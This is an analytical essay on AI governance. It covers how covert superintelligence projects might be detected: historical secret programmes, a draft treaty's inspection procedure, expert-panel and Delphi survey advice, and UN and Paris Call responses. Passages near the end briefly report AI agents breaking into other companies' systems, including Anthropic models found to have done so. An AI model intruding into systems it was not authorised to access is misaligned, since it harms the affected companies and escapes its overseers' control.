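According to Scher, secret data centres are the hardest problem, and AI that can do the research would make them harder to detect. A hidden project now needs both chips and rare human experts, so investigators can look for either. Once AI can do the research, the project will no longer need the experts, and investigators will have only the chips to look for.

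### What exposed earlier secret programmes

People who think a government could build superintelligence in secret often point to the Manhattan Project. It employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, and the American public learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima. Other secret weapons programmes lasted longer.

| Programme | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About three years from the public, but hardly at all from Soviet intelligence | Spies, and then an official announcement |
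| Soviet biological weapons programme | About 16 years before outsiders knew its scale | An anthrax leak in 1979, then a defector in 1989 |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About nine years | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, and a defector |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About two years | An exiled opposition group in 2002 |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | About three years | Western intelligence agencies in 2009 |

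The Manhattan Project did not stay secret from the Soviet Union. Soviet agents were reporting on British atomic research by 1941, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later passed on the bomb's design while working at Los Alamos. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin to tell him. Investigators could similarly check whether AI researchers have stopped publishing, though this would be weaker evidence today because companies already leave so much of their research unpublished.

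The Soviet biological weapons programme is a much better example. It expanded in the 1970s, after the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The programme's scale became clear only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

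If 30,000 people worked on a secret project for 16 years and one of them revealed it, that would be one disclosure per 480,000 person-years. At the same rate, a project with 287 contributors, as many as GPT-4 had, would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of exposure in a year. American companies keep secrets far less well, as the leaks from Anthropic and OpenAI showed. But those most likely to run a covert state project may also be the best able to keep their staff silent.

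Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss secret work. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly went to Iraq's nuclear complex at Tuwaitha and saw the buildings that Iraq had declared, while secret work went on in others nearby. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved stronger rules that let its inspectors look for undeclared material. But a country can still refuse access. In 1993 the agency asked North Korea for a special inspection, after laboratory samples and satellite images cast doubt on the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

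The comparison with AI is imperfect. A hidden AI project would be harder to detect in one way, because it leaves nothing like the particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth from enrichment plants, but easier in another, because the chips come from very few factories. The list of past cases is also biased, since it can't include programmes that were never exposed. Even the short delays before discovery are discouraging, because a project that needed only a year or two to reach its goal would have finished before most of the listed programmes were discovered.

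### How the draft treaty would handle a suspicion

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for a world in which the United States and China have both decided that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, and acknowledge that the political will does not exist today. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold for California's disclosure law. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site.

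If one country suspected another of running a covert project, the process would go like this:

1. The suspecting country notifies the other, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the suspecting country asks the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection.
3. If the Council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
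4. Inspectors whom both countries have approved visit the site and report only what bears on the treaty. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
5. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

The treaty also allows "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. A country that takes one has to say publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop when the threat is over. Other members promise not to retaliate. Apart from these rules, this is much like the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

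A serious flaw in the procedure is that, as written, either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. They are the Council's only two initial members, and it can approve an inspection only by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. A country with credible evidence may take protective action without prior approval, and the Council reviews the case afterwards. China could therefore find it procedurally easier to attack an American data centre than to inspect it. Requiring a large majority to block an inspection would help, though with two members the inspected country would also have to lose its vote.

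### Intrusion, sovereignty and false alarms

Companies and armies have good reason to keep inspectors away from their computers, which may hold model weights or military secrets. Baker and his co-authors propose running the checks on small clusters that both sides help to secure. The inspectors would supply and run the machines, while the inspected country would control everything that leaves the room, which could be just a "yes" or "no". Baker and his co-authors would also limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months. The draft treaty covers far smaller clusters, many of which could belong to universities or small companies. It offers military sites more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, though the proposal acknowledges that this may look unfair.

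Checks on research intrude further into people's lives. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers and secured offices where they could not bring their own devices, and Scher warns that a government could turn such powers against its political opponents. The reply in the treaty proposal is that superintelligence could give between one and ten people far more power than any inspector would have. This argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, and it doesn't make the monitoring safer. The proposal's practical safeguards are more useful: narrow legal powers, shared international control and openness about how officials use those powers.

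Despite concerns about sovereignty, countries have accepted more outside monitoring than one might expect. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect missile sites. Short-notice challenge inspections have a weaker record. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse one, but according to Scher no country has ever asked for one. Governments may fear that a rival would request one in return, or that they would be embarrassed if an inspection found nothing.

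False alarms would be common even with good methods. Suppose that one of 500 large data centres hides a forbidden project, and that a method flags 95% of sites with such a project and 5% of sites without one. It will flag about 25 sites by mistake, so a flagged site has less than a 4% chance of hiding the project. If a second method is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, a site that both methods flag has a 42% chance. This is the best argument for combining methods as different as satellite images and whistleblowers, but a 42% chance is still far too low to justify an air strike.

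Baker and his co-authors would therefore have inspectors respond to an ambiguous finding in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation and then investigate the site. If doubts remained, they could demand closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty. A shutdown is especially useful because it stops any forbidden work while inspectors investigate, and if the suspicion proves wrong, the owner loses only some computing time.

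## What expert panels advise on secret development and crime

Inspectors can do little until governments agree to let them in, and experts disagree about what governments should agree to. The Millennium Project, a non-profit think tank that studies the future, has been collecting experts' advice on AGI since 2023. It asked directly about organised crime, and secret development came up in answers to several other questions.

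For the first phase of its study, the Millennium Project drew up 22 questions and gathered the views of 55 experts and public figures from the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Canada and the EU, who could answer as few questions as they liked. It defined AGI as AI that can edit its own code, act autonomously, and solve new problems at least as well as people, so most of the advice concerns systems far more capable than the chatbots that fraudsters use today.

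### Three answers to organised crime

Only ten of the 55 contributors have an entry under the question of how to keep organised criminals and terrorists from using AGI. Several would rely on policing and treaties. Irakli Beridze, of the UN's crime and justice research institute, described the training that the institute and Interpol give police officers on how criminals might use AI and how to use AI against them. Yudong Yang, of Alibaba's research institute, recommended better cybersecurity, restrictions on selling and using AGI, and more intelligence sharing between countries. An anonymous contributor from the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations wanted a treaty linked to international criminal law, with Interpol helping to enforce it.

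This advice suits the crimes that police have documented, in which gangs rent or download a company's model. It would do less about a gang that trained its own model, since restrictions on sales wouldn't affect that gang.

An anonymous retired expert from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took that possibility more seriously. The expert doubted that people could ever reliably control a superintelligence, so wanted nobody to build one. The expert thought that stopping terrorists and gangs from building one would get harder as the technology spread, and that the greatest danger might come from doomsday cults that want humanity to die out. The expert's "best, albeit imperfect" solution was a social norm against building superintelligence, strong enough that people would notice suspicious activity and report it.

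Such a norm would require few resources and could make employees more willing to expose a secret project. But it would be weakest against the cults that worried the expert most, because their members would share the goal and their neighbours would see only a building full of computers. The expert also thought that an international body should have the right to invade a country and replace its leaders if nothing less would stop it from building such a system. This follows from the premise that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, so enforcement could not fail even once. Anyone who doubts that premise has much less reason to accept the conclusion.

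Ben Goertzel, whose company runs a network for AI programs, disagreed with the other contributors about which criminals to worry about. He called parts of the American, Chinese and Russian governments the largest criminal and terrorist organisations on the planet, and wanted more money for decentralised AI that no government or large company controls. He accepted that smaller crime syndicates would use it too. But he argued that criminals also use the Internet and the Linux operating system, and that both have done more good than harm because well-meaning users outnumber the rest.

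Goertzel is right that a policy aimed only at gangs would ignore the groups with the most money and chips. His comparison, like Zuckerberg's argument for giving everybody a superintelligence, works for software flaws but applies poorly to biological weapons.

The Millennium Project interviewed some of the 55 and received written replies from others, but it took the views of the rest from statements they had made online. Elon Musk's entry under the crime question calls for a regulator to stop companies cutting corners but mentions neither crime nor terrorism, so he may have been talking about something else. Elsewhere the study prints answers from ChatGPT, which isn't on the list of 55. A press release by The Millennium Project (2026) still described the material as coming from "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers".

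### Making secrecy less attractive

Yang answered a question about preventing an AGI arms race by proposing to reduce the incentives for countries and organisations to develop AGI in secret. He suggested transparency requirements for research, limits on transfers of technology and data, and international standards. Transparency requirements would make secrecy riskier if somebody enforced them. Limits on transfers could easily encourage secrecy, as American limits on chip exports did when they created a market for smugglers.

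Lambert Hogenhout, a data and technology chief at the UN Secretariat, thought people could create AI "more or less unnoticeably" because researchers publish their methods and the hardware is widely available. That is true of small models, but not of a frontier training run.

The retired OECD expert thought an agreement would need monitoring good enough to assure every country that the others weren't cheating. Goertzel expected governments to sign treaties and ignore them, and said real control would require a worldwide police state, because each advance in AI reduces the number of computers needed for a given level of intelligence. Their disagreement depends heavily on how much hardware AGI will require, because inspectors could watch a few huge data centres but not every small cluster of chips.

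A participant in the study's second phase made a more promising proposal, which was to give early access to the best chips and research to developers who volunteer for monitoring. This person warned that compulsory registration "just leads to clandestine systems". Under the proposal, a company that hid its work would fall behind its open competitors. The offer would mean little to a state that expected superintelligence to bring it permanent dominance, and it could speed up AI development. But it is one of the few suggestions in the study that would give developers a selfish reason to be open.

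### How the Delphi survey worked

The second phase was a Real-Time Delphi survey. In a traditional Delphi survey, which RAND researchers developed during the Cold War, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer another questionnaire based on the first. This is meant to let them learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior or talks the most. The real-time version has no rounds, so participants can return at any time before the deadline to read other people's comments and revise their own answers.

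The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the results of a survey that ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question. They rated possible rules for AGI and judged how effective five models of global governance would be. The table gives the published share of favourable ratings and the share of unfavourable ratings, calculated from the vote counts. The remaining ratings were "50/50".

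| Model | High or very high | Low or very low | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, working with narrow AI systems that carry out specific tasks | 51% | 20% | 179 |
| A UN agency for AGI, with some work left to existing international bodies | 47% | 24% | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that no one owns | 45% | 25% | 187 |
| The most powerful chips kept in a few computing centres under international supervision | 42% | 36% | 180 |
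| A UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% | 26% | 190 |

No model was clearly the favourite. Even a random sample of this size would give each percentage a margin of error of about 7 points, and this sample was not random.

Participants rated each model separately, so the 45% for decentralised AGI does not mean that 45% preferred it to a UN agency. It is also not an estimate of the chance that AGI will emerge from a network. The question asked how "effective" such an emergence would be, which is an odd thing to ask about an event, and several people instead wrote that it would happen anyway. The question also named Goertzel's SingularityNET as its example.

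Supervised computing centres would probably do the most to prevent secret projects, but they also drew the most opposition. One participant objected that anybody with a good gaming computer could develop AI, but this overlooks the difference between small models and frontier models. Another pointed out that countries outside the treaty could still build unregulated AGI. That is a serious problem, although the few manufacturers of advanced chips could refuse to supply them.

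The ratings of individual rules follow a similar pattern. When participants scored features of a UN agency and its licensing system out of ten, 66% gave a 9 or 10 to the ability to deter AGI arms races. Only 47% scored unscheduled inspections that highly, and only 38% the power to intercept the chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders. Many participants evidently rated the goal of restraining a race above the intrusive measures it might require.

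These rules were also meant only for nonmilitary AGI. One participant predicted that AGI would emerge first from unregulated military research, in which case the licences would not cover the first AGI.

Another participant wrote that "AGI can be developed secretly and operate in our infrastructures", and feared that people would have no effective protection against its decisions. This is a fair summary of the worry about hidden projects, but the participant gave no evidence and didn't estimate how likely such a project is. Someone else thought that superintelligence might emerge by stealth, and another person replied that this was exactly why somebody should watch for early signs. That proposal was fairly popular, with 59% giving it a 9 or 10.

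### What the ratings can and cannot establish

The survey is good evidence of the range of arguments. These include the objection that registration drives developers into hiding, the idea of rewarding openness with chips, and the gap left by military research. A government drafting a law would do well to address each of them, however many people raised it.

The Millennium Project's panel can't establish how likely a secret AGI project is, because participants weren't asked for probabilities or chosen in a way that would make an average meaningful. The Millennium Project recruited them through its "Nodes", the local groups it works with around the world, and through its other contacts. About 39% came from Europe, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa. They included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, along with consultants, lawyers, statisticians and two science fiction authors. This is a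 reasonable mix for discussing how to govern AGI, but few of these people would know whether anybody could hide a large training run. The 90% chance of a singularity within six years given in one comment is a single person's estimate from 2023.

The published results give only the final ratings, so readers can't tell whether the discussion changed anyone's mind, which is the main attraction of the Delphi method. The reported size of the panel also varies. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes a survey of 335 people, while an article by Jerome Glenn, the think tank's chief executive, refers to 299 people from 47 countries. Only 229 people answered any questions, and fewer than 200 rated any one governance model.

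### Advice to the United Nations

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly then asked Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on the subject, according to the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. The Council consists of former Assembly presidents and can advise the General Assembly, but it cannot commit any government to anything. David Wood, who worked on the think tank's study, compares the Council to Britain's House of Lords in his blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025).

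The panel's nine members, including Russell, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Lan Xue of China, all served in a personal capacity. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced the panel's report on 28 May 2025. In the Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), the members all agree that AGI could well arrive within the decade.

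The panel mentioned organised crime among the threats to essential services such as power, finance and health care. Glenn repeats the warning almost word for word in English in *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, writing that without national deterrence and international coordination, groups ranging from terrorists to transnational organised crime could use AGI for large-scale cyberattacks. Like most of the answers from 2023, this warning is about criminals using AGI rather than building it.

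The panel wanted a special session of the General Assembly to consider four proposals:

1. An observatory would track AGI research and give governments early warning of dangers.
2. A certification system would check that AGI was secure, under control and not deceptive.
3. A framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves details for later, would define levels of risk and "red lines" that developers must not cross.
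4. A study would examine whether the UN should have an AGI agency, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The proposed observatory is the panel's most relevant proposal for secret development, but the panel did not explain how the observatory would learn about work that developers hide. An observatory that relied on published research would have missed the unreleased models of 2026. It would need confidential reports from companies, information from intelligence agencies or a right to inspect, and governments would have to grant each of these separately.

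Some critics consider new UN bodies premature because nobody has yet shown what existing agencies can't do. Glenn answers that agreements take years to negotiate, and nothing stops companies from innovating in the meantime. This is a good reason to start talking early, but a weaker reason to fix the details early. Hogenhout pointed out in 2023 that the atomic bomb already existed when governments set up an agency to monitor nuclear technology, whereas an AGI agency would have to deal with a danger that nobody had clearly defined.

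A second UN panel shows how much such advice depends on who gives it. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres announced that 40 experts had been confirmed for a scientific panel on AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides from May, Glenn (2026) quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, as saying that it has no working group on AGI. According to Bengio, most members worried far more about present harms, inequality and concentrated power, and some resisted any discussion of losing control of AI. He said the resistance came from ordinary academics as well as members with links to industry. The panel that Glenn assembled had treated loss of control as one of its main concerns, but neither panel's emphasis shows how large the risk is.

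### Five scenarios to 2035

In August 2026 the Millennium Project published all three phases of its study in a 169-page report, *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*. The new part is a set of five scenarios for how AGI governance might turn out by 2035, ranging from failure to success. Goertzel, Glenn, Wood, the futurist Jose Cordeiro and the Bulgarian researcher Mariana Todorova each wrote one.

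Scenarios are useful for testing a plan. The retired OECD expert recommended testing every proposed treaty against many possible futures, including one in which a single group takes over the institution meant to enforce it. But the five scenarios do not each have a one in five chance of happening, and they are not independent opinions, since four of the authors belonged to the team that ran the study. The expert views in the first part of the report are a record, impressive in places, of what people expected in 2023, before Moltbook existed and before AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

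### What governments have done

Governments have moved towards some of this advice without accepting its most demanding parts. In a preliminary report published in July 2026, the UN's scientific panel concluded that there was still time to set up effective global governance, though perhaps not for long (UNRIC, *AI explained*). Guterres told UN News (2026) that the panel was "clear-eyed" about the harm AI could do as well as its benefits. On 23 November he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026).

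The secretary-general's deadline fits Glenn's argument for urgency better than it fits Glenn's estimate that such systems take years to create. Independent oversight would also go further than the panel's observatory if the overseers could examine companies' models. But a secretary-general can only ask for such oversight, and the countries that would have to open their data centres would decide whether to agree.

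A smaller group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

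Beridze argued in 2023 that companies must take part in any negotiations, as the chemical industry did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Paris Call included them. The shared alerts could also be valuable, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own models' break-ins.

The promise of outside testing is much weaker, because the words "where appropriate" leave room for a company to decide that testing a particular model is not appropriate. Goertzel had predicted that voluntary agreements would adapt faster than treaties and that companies would break them when it suited them. But a developer that signed the Paris Call might be able to keep its most capable model from outside testers without breaking the agreement.

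Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, nor did Google or Meta. It therefore places no obligation on the two governments best able to run a large secret project, and no declaration will persuade criminals to report their own work. In the 2023 study, Bengio expected China to join talks because every government fears losing control, while an anonymous contributor from the Russian Academy of Science thought that both powers would do anything to keep their lead. The two countries' absence from one declaration doesn't settle that disagreement.
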